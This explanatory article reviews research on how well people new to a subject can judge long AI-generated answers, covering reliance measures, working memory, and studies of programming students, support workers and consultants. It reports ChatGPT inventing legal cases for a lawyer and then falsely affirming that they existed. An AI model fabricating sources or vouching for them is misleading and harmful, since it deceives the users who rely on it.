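# How well people new to a subject can judge long AI answers

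## Who counts as a novice, and what judging an AI answer involves

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT answer requests with text or computer code, often at length, and the person who asked has to decide what to do with the result. For example, someone a few weeks into learning Python might ask for a program that totals a month's spending from a bank file. The system returns forty lines of code that run without an error message and print a total, but one line adds the refunds in the file when it should subtract them. An experienced programmer might notice the mistake, or would at least test the program on three transactions whose total is easy to work out by hand. The beginner has to decide whether to keep the code and the total based mostly on how they look.

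### Two kinds of inexperience

Discussions of "beginners" and AI often confuse novices with first-time AI users. A *novice* knows little about the subject of the task, whatever their skill elsewhere. A *first-time AI user* has little experience with generative AI, but may well be an *expert* in the subject, meaning someone who knows enough to do or check the task without AI.

A person can be new to a subject but practised at using AI, or the reverse. In the Irish Times' *Not a Coder?* (2025), a journalist who cannot write a line of Python describes several months of building software with AI, including a tool that transcribes and summarises podcasts and an app that helps plan a child's school lunch from what is in the fridge.

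Steven Schwartz was in the opposite position. He had practised as a litigator in New York for about thirty years but had never used ChatGPT until early 2023, when he asked it for precedents in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. ChatGPT made up cases, and he cited them. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) records his testimony that he had assumed the program was "like a super search engine" and never thought it could invent a decision. Schwartz is an imperfect example because he had always practised in state courts, and the federal bankruptcy question was new to him. But he was an expert at finding out whether a cited case exists, since that is routine work for any litigator.

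Job titles are a poor guide to who is a novice. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company the same data-science task and sorted them by their self-rated experience in the skills it required. They classed a software engineer with more than ten years in the role as a novice and two product managers as experts. Glickenstein (2026) points out in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* that even within mathematics, a student may be advanced in one area and still read like a novice in another.

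Studies do not always separate inexperience with a subject from inexperience with AI tools. The 19 students observed in *It's Weird that it Knows What I Want* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) were new to both programming and the AI coding tool, so their confusion could have come from either. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025) measured the two kinds of experience separately among 36 students on a data-science course, and only technical experience predicted homework grades.

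That result relies on students' ratings of themselves, which are weak evidence of AI skill. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on a test of it, and found almost no correlation (0.055, 95 percent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies come from one research programme, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Verí adds that someone can know a great deal about AI and still rely on it badly.

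### Four outcomes, two of them errors

An answer is right or wrong, and the person who reads it accepts or rejects it. That makes four outcomes.

| | The reader accepts it | The reader rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Good judgement or good luck | Underreliance |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Good judgement or good luck |

*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting output that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the terms this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions.

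Which error is worse depends on what the person can fall back on. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor whose patients may die because he or she rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats accepting a wrong answer as the worse error for community health workers. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer still has her training, supervisors and colleagues, so the chatbot has at worst failed to help, whereas a wrong answer that she accepts can do harm. The beginner with the spending program may have only an empty file to fall back on, so for novices underreliance can mean that the task does not get done at all.

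How often people accept an AI's answers does not measure how well they judge them. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. One reader accepts exactly the 90 right ones. Another picks 90 at random, of which on average 81 are right and 9 are wrong. Both accept 90 percent of the answers, although the first judged perfectly and the second did not judge at all. A third reader, who accepts all 100 without judging any, ends up with 90 right answers, more than the reader who picked at random.

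The same ambiguity appears in real data from *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which examined tutoring decisions. Novices followed the AI more readily than experts did. As a result, they were more accurate overall and rejected good advice less often, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Whether that counts as doing better depends on how often the AI errs and how serious each error is. Yet eight of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch.

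A better method is to record the person's own answer before showing them the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme of this kind, which Schemmer and colleagues devised in 2023. It sets aside the cases where person and AI agree from the start, since these reveal nothing about whether the person can tell good advice from bad, and yields two scores:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person began wrong and the AI was right.
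- *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person holds firm, out of those where the person began right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second, which makes blind acceptance easy to detect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counted the two errors separately for teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they were initially correct. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10 percent when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

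These measures suit short questions with a single answer but work badly for a forty-line program. The beginner never wrote their own version, so there is no first answer to compare. The program can also be partly right. If one line is wrong and the beginner keeps all forty, they have relied on the AI both correctly and incorrectly. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also provide much more evidence about people without special knowledge than about how experts would have done on the same tasks, because 20 of them used lay people or online crowd workers.

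### What it takes to judge

To reject an error in an AI answer and keep the rest, a novice has to understand the words, hold the parts of the answer in mind together, know what a right answer would look like, and have some way to check. A novice who lacks any one of these may accept the error.

Understanding the words is the most basic part of judging an answer, and novices often fail at it. One student whom Prather and colleagues interviewed complained of getting code "that you do not know what it does". But a reader can follow every line and still be unable to judge the whole. Glickenstein, drawing on earlier research into how people read proofs, separates knowing what a proof says from judging whether it proves the theorem. That judgment requires a standard to compare the proof with. In Stack Overflow's *A new worst coder has entered the chat* (2025), a writer with a background in graphic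 design lacked such a standard after using an AI tool to build an app for reviewing toilets. The app was live and it worked, but the writer still asked whether it was any good.

*Verification* means checking an output against something other than how convincing it looks, such as a test, a source or one's own knowledge. Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, one of the invented cases, on free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. He could not find it but submitted it to the court anyway. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT said it was and that two legal databases carried it. This was not verification, because ChatGPT had invented the case. Castel did not believe everything Schwartz said about his state of mind, and found that he had acted in bad faith. By Schwartz's own account, though, he knew enough as a lawyer to run a check that worked, but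 explained away the result because he did not understand AI.

*Varghese* also shows why a reader needs to keep several parts in mind at once. It opens with Susan Varghese suing over a death, but later the plaintiff is Anish Varghese, a passenger who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish" but acknowledged that the invented decisions had some surface features of real ones. Either passage might seem plausible on its own, and only a reader who remembers the first when reading the second can notice the contradiction.

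### Why experts can take in more at once

*Working memory*, the handful of items a person can keep in mind at once, limits such comparisons. The psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later proposed about four *chunks*, or meaningful groups of items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates the difference with digits. By Miller's count, a person can hold about seven unrelated digits, such as 9 1 7 0 3 1 2, while by Cowan's, a person can hold twelve if they form four familiar groups, such as 911 007 101 123.

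The exact number remains in dispute, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing debate even over how to define what runs out. But grouping clearly helps. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the letters AWOLNASAMIA, which are hard to remember until the reader spots AWOL, NASA and MIA. This only helps readers who already know the acronyms. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or well-learned pairs. Those who had learned the pairs therefore recalled about twice as many words.

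Experts' knowledge of a subject lets them hold more of it in mind at once. According to *Visual chunking as a strategy for spatial thinking in STEM*, experts and novices hold roughly the same number of items in working memory, but within their own field the experts' items contain far more. These items, called chunks, can also contain other chunks, as letters make up words and words make up phrases (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011, *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*). A programmer can take in five lines of code that go through a list and keep a running total as one chunk, which leaves room to ask how they handle refunds. A beginner has to work out the loop, the variable and the indentation separately, and may have forgotten the first line by the fifth.

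Educational psychologists call the demand a task makes on working memory its *cognitive load*. The same forty lines therefore impose a heavier load on a novice than on an expert. A junior software engineer among the novices in the 2026 study by Ma and colleagues said that when the AI produced a lot of code at once, it became hard to go through and understand, let alone fix.

The laboratory figures cannot be converted into a maximum number of lines, because they come largely from people recalling digits, words and colours, while someone reading code can scroll back, take notes or run the program. They do imply that whether an output is long depends partly on the reader. A *long output* is best defined as one with more separate claims or steps than the reader can easily check one by one. By that definition, the spending program is long for the beginner and short for the engineer.

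### The 2021 warning and the views since

In 2021, before most people had used a system of this kind, OpenAI introduced Codex, a model that writes computer code and that soon powered GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's researchers warned that Codex might offer solutions that "superficially appear correct but do not actually perform the task the user intended", and that this could particularly affect novice programmers (Chen et al., 2021). They added that *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine, might become harder to guard against as such models became more capable.

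Chen and colleagues also described how users' mistakes could lead to more mistakes. Codex was trained to produce code resembling its training data, so when a user's own code contained subtle errors, the model might continue with code that looked good but was wrong, even where it was capable of better. Beginners presumably make more such errors, so the people least able to recognise bad code could also receive more of it. These were not yet findings about novices, and Chen and colleagues called for experiments on how to keep users vigilant across different levels of experience, interfaces and tasks. Computing educators took up the warning in *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022). They worried that students used to automatic suggestions would stop reading the problem carefully, and that faulty suggestions would lead them to distrust error messages, one of the few checks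 a beginner has.

There are three competing views of the problem. One is that novices are at special risk because they lack the knowledge needed to judge an answer. Another is that novices gain the most from AI, even after accounting for its errors, because their unaided work has the most room to improve. The third is that AI misleads experts too, so warning only novices would leave much of the danger unaddressed. People disagree about whether length itself makes errors harder to catch, whether knowing the subject protects people, and whether more accurate AI would solve the problem.

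## The case that novices are at special risk

People often ask an AI to do things they could not easily do themselves. Checking the result tends to take similar knowledge to doing the work, so the people who most need the help are the least able to check it. The beginner with the spending program needs the AI more than an experienced programmer does and has fewer ways to find its mistake. Each line the AI adds is also another line that could be wrong.

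The argument fits some subjects better than others, because people can sometimes judge what they could not make. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) note in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* that someone who knows nothing about art can quickly tell whether they like a generated picture, but a non-expert will struggle to evaluate a generated program. A contract or a proof is more like the program. Mahmoud (2026) also warns in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, a review of research on teaching software engineering, that fluent output can be most persuasive to the learners who know least.

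### How missed errors add up

Some simple arithmetic shows why length matters to this view. Suppose an answer makes *n* separate claims, each wrong with probability *p*, and its reader catches any given error with probability *d*. A claim misleads the reader if it is wrong and the reader fails to notice, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The reader therefore gets past one claim safely with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), and past all *n* with that number raised to the power *n*. The chance that at least one error slips through is

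1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

Suppose 2 percent of claims are wrong, and an expert catches 80 percent of the errors while a novice catches 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| | 5 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains at least one error | 10% | 55% |
| An expert misses at least one error | 2% | 15% |
| A novice misses at least one error | 8% | 48% |

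The novice is only 6 percentage points more likely than the expert to miss an error in the short answer, but 33 points more likely in the long, 40-claim one. Reading the long answer carefully, rather than accepting it unread, lowers the novice's chance of accepting an error only from 55 percent to 48 percent.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. But one misunderstanding can produce several wrong claims in the same answer. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer answers, and both readers would be misled less often than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that a reader catches the same share of errors in a long answer as in a short one. If readers tire or skim, the figures for 40 claims are too low. The formula also does not count correct claims that a reader wrongly rejects, or distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones.

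Under the formula, both experts and novices are likely to miss an error in an extremely long answer. With 400 claims, the expert misses at least one error about 80 percent of the time, and the novice almost always does. The expert still misses far fewer errors in total, but neither can safely accept the whole answer after one reading.

### Beginners and the first coding assistants

The earliest evidence for the claim that novices catch few errors comes from April 2022, when Prather and colleagues observed 19 first-year students in the last week of an introductory programming course at an American university. Each student had 30 minutes to write a program modelled on the game Minesweeper with help from Copilot. Students could press Tab to accept a suggestion, or ignore it and keep typing. A researcher in the room took notes while the student thought aloud.

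Prather and colleagues described two patterns that earlier research on experienced programmers had not reported. In *shepherding*, students spent most of their time trying to get Copilot to produce the code they thought they needed, and wrote little from scratch. Some typed out a suggestion letter by letter instead of pressing Tab to accept it. Thirteen of the 19 students accepted at least one suggestion and then deleted it unchanged. In *drifting*, students moved without direction from one suggestion to the next, accepting code, adapting it, deleting it and starting again. When the suggested code was wrong to begin with, adapting it took them further from a working program.

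Long suggestions caused particular trouble. One student said that some were "too big" and that reading them took up time better spent thinking. Another wanted to know how to make Copilot "only do one line and not the entire thing". A third expected to grow complacent and stop proofreading the longer pieces. Students could tell more quickly whether a short suggestion was useful, and were less likely to change or delete it after accepting it. Prather and colleagues suspected that long suggestions overloaded beginners' working memory, but left that for others to test.

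Some students also misunderstood what the tool did. One spent several minutes accepting suggestions while talking as if Copilot would check the finished program too. Prather and colleagues did not count how many errors the students accepted, so *d* cannot be calculated from their study. Some of the behaviour can also be interpreted more favourably, since a student who types out a suggestion letter by letter may be reading it more carefully than one who presses Tab.

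A later study by the same group shows more clearly how some beginners go wrong, though many do not. For *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) gave 21 beginners Copilot and ChatGPT and tracked their eye movements. The students had 35 minutes to write a program that reads a series of numbers and reports whether more are positive or negative. Twenty finished, but ten of the 21 lost track of the problem or of their own progress, which Prather and colleagues call *metacognitive difficulties*. These ten took about 23 minutes on average, compared with about 12 for the other eleven.

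One of the ten students went wrong because of a single Copilot suggestion, a line that created five variables, one for each number a user might enter. The sample data contained four numbers, so the student deleted the fifth variable and guessed that the program would only ever receive four, though the problem description didn't include that limit. The student built the rest of the program on that guess, with Copilot filling in much of the code, and it passed 1 of 25 tests.

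Students who did well used the same tools differently. The fastest, who finished in five minutes, chose the variables first, then read the loop that Copilot suggested and compared it with the problem description. The student accepted the loop because it matched the plan. Another accepted only 2 of 20 suggestions and finished in under seven minutes. These students seemed to be developing knowledge of what does not work, which lets a person dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance. Prather and colleagues call this *negative expertise*, a term they borrow from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky.

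They also report that students with difficulties accepted 34.1 percent of Copilot's suggestions, against 24.5 percent for the rest. These averages appear to count the one student who failed to finish, and who had five difficulties, among those who had none. Moving that student narrows the gap to 32.5 percent against 25.1 percent. Chance could easily produce a gap that size in groups this small, so the case studies are better evidence than the averages.

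Nine of the ten struggling students ended up with a working program, which is perhaps the most worrying result. In an earlier study that set the same problem without AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time and knew they had failed. With AI, most of those who struggled seemed to think they understood more than they did. One said ChatGPT was more like a personal tutor than a source of answers, then copied its program and asked the researcher how a loop stops. Prather and colleagues inferred this false confidence from what students said and did, because they did not test understanding separately.

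Beginners may also have trouble before they start judging an answer. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 120 students at three American institutions who had taken only one programming course. Each student saw the name of a function with a few examples of its inputs and correct outputs, and described in English what it should do. Codex then wrote the code, and a website tested it and showed which examples it got wrong. Each student attempted eight of 48 problems, all at the level of the course they had just completed. The students eventually solved 57 percent of their problems, but only 24 percent of their attempts produced working code, and one student succeeded after 32 attempts.

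These figures mostly measure how well students asked for code, because the website checked the code for them. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if beginners struggle even with that help, they will struggle more when they must also check the code themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They did ask students, after the last attempt at each problem, whether the code was correct. Students said yes about 590 times, and in about 50 of those cases the code had failed a test whose result was on the screen. Some of those answers may have been careless clicks.

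Students' backgrounds also affected what looked familiar to them in the study. Codex sometimes used a *list comprehension*, a compact way of building a list in Python, which one of the three colleges taught and another did not. At the college that taught it, students said in 61 percent of responses to such code that they might have written it that way, against 38 percent at the other. Students who had programmed outside the course also wrote better requests, which Nguyen and colleagues estimate had a 24 percent chance of producing working code on a single try, against 17 percent for other students' requests.

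### Working code that its author does not understand

Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked more directly at whether people understand the code they produce with AI. Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, asked ten undergraduates to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. With Copilot, they finished the first task 35 percent faster and passed an average of 6.3 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. In interviews, students worried that they did not know how or why the suggestions worked, but the researchers did not test their understanding.

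Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, used the same application with 15 graduate students and added a test of how well they understood it. With Copilot, students again did better on the task, taking half as long over the first part and passing 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. They scored 52 percent on the comprehension test after working without Copilot and 48 percent after working with it, a difference chance could easily produce. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application better by the second round and might have been expected to score higher. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 out of 15 for comprehension.

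The students who understood more went back 10.8 times on average to look at the code after writing some of it, compared with 2.3 times for those who understood less. The students who understood less spent about three times as large a share of their session reading Copilot's replies. Checking may have improved understanding, or students who already understood more may have found it easier to check. Qiao and colleagues cannot tell which, because they studied 15 people and did not randomly assign them to ways of working.

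The most useful experiment on whether novices are at special risk is in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026). It measured what 54 computer science students knew about web programming, then gave them 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own program.

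Students who used the agent built better websites in less time than those who used the chatbot, but understood them much less well. Among the agent's users, prior knowledge made little difference to the quality of the websites, because nearly all of them were good, but it strongly predicted how well students understood what they had built. Among the chatbot's users, the more knowledgeable students also built better websites. A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished websites therefore could not have told which of the agent's users would be able to explain them.

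The students then had 20 minutes to add three features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did not do much better than the others, even though they started from better programs. Balepur and colleagues calculate that among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent were worse at extending theirs. They also found that agent users with fewer lines in their main file understood their programs better. They treat this finding as exploratory, and the explanation may be that abler students ended up with shorter programs.

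However, understanding a program differs from catching its errors. Half of the questions required students to recall or recognise parts of their code, whereas someone checking a program can look at it. Students who used the agent did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on predicting how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which is arguably the type closest to noticing a bug.

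In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) directly tested how well people catch errors. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with an AI chat. The experimenter then planted errors in both, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. On average, participants found 11 percent more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and took 20 percent less time. People who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Code thus seems somewhat harder to check when someone else wrote it. A novice who has an AI write the whole program is always in that position, but the study's averages do not show whether the disadvantage is larger for novices than for experts.

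### Small samples, older models and few experts

Many of these studies are small. Samples of 10, 15, 19 and 21 students are enough to show how people go wrong, but far too small to show how often. The two largest studies do not show how often either, because in both of them software told the students when the code was wrong.

The larger of the two also gives the best reason to think novices are more capable than this view suggests. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, analysed the work of 917 students in a first programming course who used an AI to write short C programs. Whenever the AI's code passed a set of hidden tests, the platform tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug, such as a loop that ran one step too far. When a student's first faulty program had a planted bug and the student chose to edit it by hand, the student fixed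 it without further help from the AI 92 percent of the time. The figure was 63 percent for faulty programs that the AI had produced on its own, often because the student had described the task badly.

So beginners can usually repair one small mistake in an otherwise correct program if they know it is there. The students in Pădurean and colleagues' study were told to expect mistakes, and the tests confirmed them. The beginner with the spending program has no such warning. Whether novices are at special risk may therefore depend heavily on whether they have a test and think to run it.

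The models in these studies are also out of date. The students observed in 2022 used Codex, which then solved roughly 70 to 80 percent of introductory exercises. The 2026 studies used newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, but these are well behind the best available at the end of 2026. In the formula, a better model lowers *p*, the share of claims that are wrong, but does not by itself raise *d*, the share of the remaining errors that a novice catches. The old studies are therefore a poor guide to how often novices now receive bad code, but a better guide to what happens when they do.

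The most serious weakness is the lack of experts, because "special" risk implies a comparison. Prather and colleagues compared their beginners with experienced programmers whom other researchers had watched on different tasks. They acknowledge that more experienced students had also got lost while repairing Copilot's code. Balepur and colleagues come closer because they measured knowledge and tested everyone on the same task, but their "experts" were students who did well on a 12-question quiz. *AI Knows Best?* compares novices with experts, but on tutoring decisions rather than forty lines of code.

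People with more knowledge may also catch fewer errors than the worked example assumes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written *assertions*, which are statements of what should be true at a given point in a program. They judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If experts caught 50 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, they would miss at least one error in 33 percent of the 40-claim answers, up from 15 percent. Novices would still do worse, missing at least one in 48 percent of the answers, but the gap would be less than half as large.

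## The case that novices gain the most

A novice who misses more of an AI's errors than an expert does may still be better off using it, because the novice would probably do the task badly alone. On this view, a novice's results with AI should be compared with the same novice's results without it.

Suppose an AI answers 80 percent of a set of questions correctly. Working alone, an expert would get 85 percent right and a novice 40 percent. As in the earlier example, the expert catches 80 percent of the AI's errors and the novice 20 percent. Anyone who catches an error then answers the question unaided. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that the person catches and *u* the person's accuracy alone, the share of questions that the person gets right with AI is

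*a* + (1 − *a*)*du*

| | Alone | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85% | 94% | 9 points |
| Novice | 40% | 82% | 42 points |

The novice still ends up with nearly three times as many wrong answers as the expert, but gains almost five times as much from using AI. With these invented figures, AI helps the novice as long as it is right more than about 35 percent of the time, while the expert needs it to be right more than 53 percent of the time. Keeping AI from novices until they can check it would therefore deny it to the people with the most to gain. Limiting its answers to what novices can check might also deprive them of some of that gain, if the cuts removed something they needed.

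The calculation assumes that nobody rejects a right answer and that every error is equally bad. It also treats a failure the novice knows about as no better than an error the novice misses, which favors AI.

### Support staff and consultants

The largest body of workplace evidence for this view comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 people who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave them an AI assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because its supplier could train only a few people each week. The researchers could therefore compare workers who had just received the assistant with those still waiting for it.

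Workers resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with the assistant, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more. The most skilled fifth resolved no more an hour than before, and their customer ratings and the share of problems they resolved fell slightly. Workers with the assistant did as well after two months on the job as workers without it did after more than six. Managers chose who got access and when, which could have distorted the results, but the gains were similar among 22 workers the company picked at random for a pilot.

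The supplier had trained the assistant on past chats and marked those from the best performers. Beginners therefore received suggestions modelled on what their most successful colleagues wrote, while those colleagues had little to learn from the suggestions.

The assistant suggested single replies and links to the company's technical documents, so the support staff never had to judge anything like a forty-line program. It offered nothing when it had too little training data on a problem. Workers followed 38 percent of its suggestions on average, and a customer could often find out quickly whether the advice worked. The study is good evidence for giving novices AI, but it gives little reason not to shorten the answers they get, because the answers in the study were already short.

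A rise in problems resolved per hour may also reflect faster work more than better solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service in which AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, most of the average gain came from speed, although the least skilled workers also resolved a larger share of their chats.

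Management consultants write longer and more varied work. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Everyone first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to continue without it, use GPT-4, or use GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks for inventing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. Graders rated the AI users' work 30 to 34 percent higher than that of consultants without AI. The AI users also completed about 12 percent more tasks and worked about 25 percent faster. AI users who had done worse on the first task improved more than those who had done better.

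The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

Without AI, 84.5 percent of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6 percent did, and with GPT-4 and the short introduction to using AI, only 60 percent did, so the training did not prevent the drop. This fits the calculation above, because people who would do well alone can lose a lot of accuracy when the AI is usually wrong.

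Graders who did not know the right brand also scored how clear and coherent each recommendation was. They gave the two AI groups averages of 6.9 and 7.3 out of 10, and consultants without AI 5.9. Even among consultants who recommended the wrong brand, those who used AI scored higher. A client who lacked the knowledge to check the recommendation would have been in much the same position as the graders.

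The brand case was a single task, and the consultants used a model from spring 2023. A current model might well solve it. But the consultants were working in their own field, on the kind of problem their employer uses to select applicants, and many still didn't notice that the AI had led them to the wrong answer.

### Wider gaps in education

The weaker consultants were not weak by ordinary standards, since their employer hires about 1 percent of applicants. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026) put the consultants' gains at about 43 percent for the bottom half and 17 percent for the top half. Some of that difference may be chance, because people selected for a low first score tend to score higher the next time anyway. More importantly, companies usually hire people with similar schooling for the same job, so studies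 inside companies provide little evidence about larger differences in education.

Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina. The more educated group had completed more than half of a degree, and the less educated group had completed less than half or had not gone beyond secondary school. Each person received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a short report and reply with a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

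Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 *standard deviations* higher. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group would be ahead of about 71 percent of the less educated group. With AI, the gap shrank by three-quarters, to 0.139. Both groups improved, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834. Less educated people with AI did considerably better than more educated people without it.

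Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The boss, who had not yet read the email, asked for the root cause, and two multiple-choice questions tested whether people had understood and remembered the report. In the less educated group, those who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had worked alone. This is evidence against the fear that using AI leaves people worse off when they later work without it. But the gain was small compared with 1.242 on the task itself, and it came entirely from the question about the root cause. The less educated people who had used AI also still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than the more educated people who had used it.

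Perhaps so little carried over because people often pasted in the assistant's text, and a person can paste in a good diagnosis without being able to explain it five minutes later. Among those who used the assistant, 64 percent of replies included its text pasted in whole, and less educated people were about 10 percentage points more likely to do this.

The less educated participants were not necessarily novices at the task, because the report contained all the information they needed and the problem required no specialist knowledge. The experiment shows that AI can help people who are less practised at reasoning and writing, but it tells us less about people who can't check an answer because they don't know the subject.

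The pattern does not hold everywhere. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment by Otis and colleagues in which AI advice helped Kenyan entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well and hurt those whose businesses were doing badly. They also cite Daniotti and colleagues, who found that gains among more than 160,000 software developers went mainly to experienced ones. One possible reason is that a support worker only has to choose a reply to the question on the screen, while an entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business and may wait months to find out whether it was good.

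### Planning an article and writing one

How far people are from the subject also seems to affect how much AI can help them. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this at IG, a large British online trading company. Employees planned and then wrote an article about investing for the company's website, some with AI.

*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 78 people. Twelve were web analysts, whose job included such articles. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who did related work, and 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, whose work was unrelated. With AI, the marketing and technology specialists both planned about as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists wrote noticeably worse articles.

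| | Plan, average score out of 5 | Article, average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

People who used AI also took much less time, averaging 23 minutes to plan and 22 to write, compared with 63 and 87 minutes for people without it.

The technologists struggled partly because they made the AI's drafts worse. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) draws on interviews from the experiment, which Bojinov helped to run. Marketing specialists could tell which parts of a draft worked and improve the rest. Technologists approached the article as they would technical documentation. They cut persuasive phrases, removed lines that invited readers to act, and shortened the text so much that search engines were less likely to rank it highly. One data scientist did not fully understand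 what the AI was doing and "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

These edits were a form of underreliance, since the technologists threw out text that suited its purpose. Some might have scored higher by submitting the draft untouched, and telling them to be more sceptical could have made their articles worse. This supports the view that novices have a lot to gain from AI, but it also shows that they can lose part of the gain when they try to judge the text themselves.

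The groups were small, especially the group of 12 web analysts. The graders also scored the articles for clarity and competent writing, so the results do not show whether the articles' claims about investing were true.

### Whether novices learn from the help

Novices who learn while using AI get better at working alone and at catching its errors, so both *u* and *d* rise. Those who only hand over the work will need AI just as much next year and be no better at checking it.

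The support staff seemed to learn from the assistant. During outages, people who had used it still did better than they had before they got it. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped students learn an unfamiliar subject in a classroom setting. In the study, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half of the sessions allowed AI. Students then took a test, and a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, all without help.

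Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their new essays were clearer and more relevant to the question. They did not think they knew more than the other students did. They were more likely to break the rules during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating explains at most about a third of the 6.7-point gain.

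However, the weakest students gained the least. Students in the bottom quarter for college grades or admissions tests improved their test scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 to 0.40 in most of the higher quarters. These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern is the opposite of that for support staff and consultants, so AI may add the least to weak performers' knowledge even if it raises their output the most.

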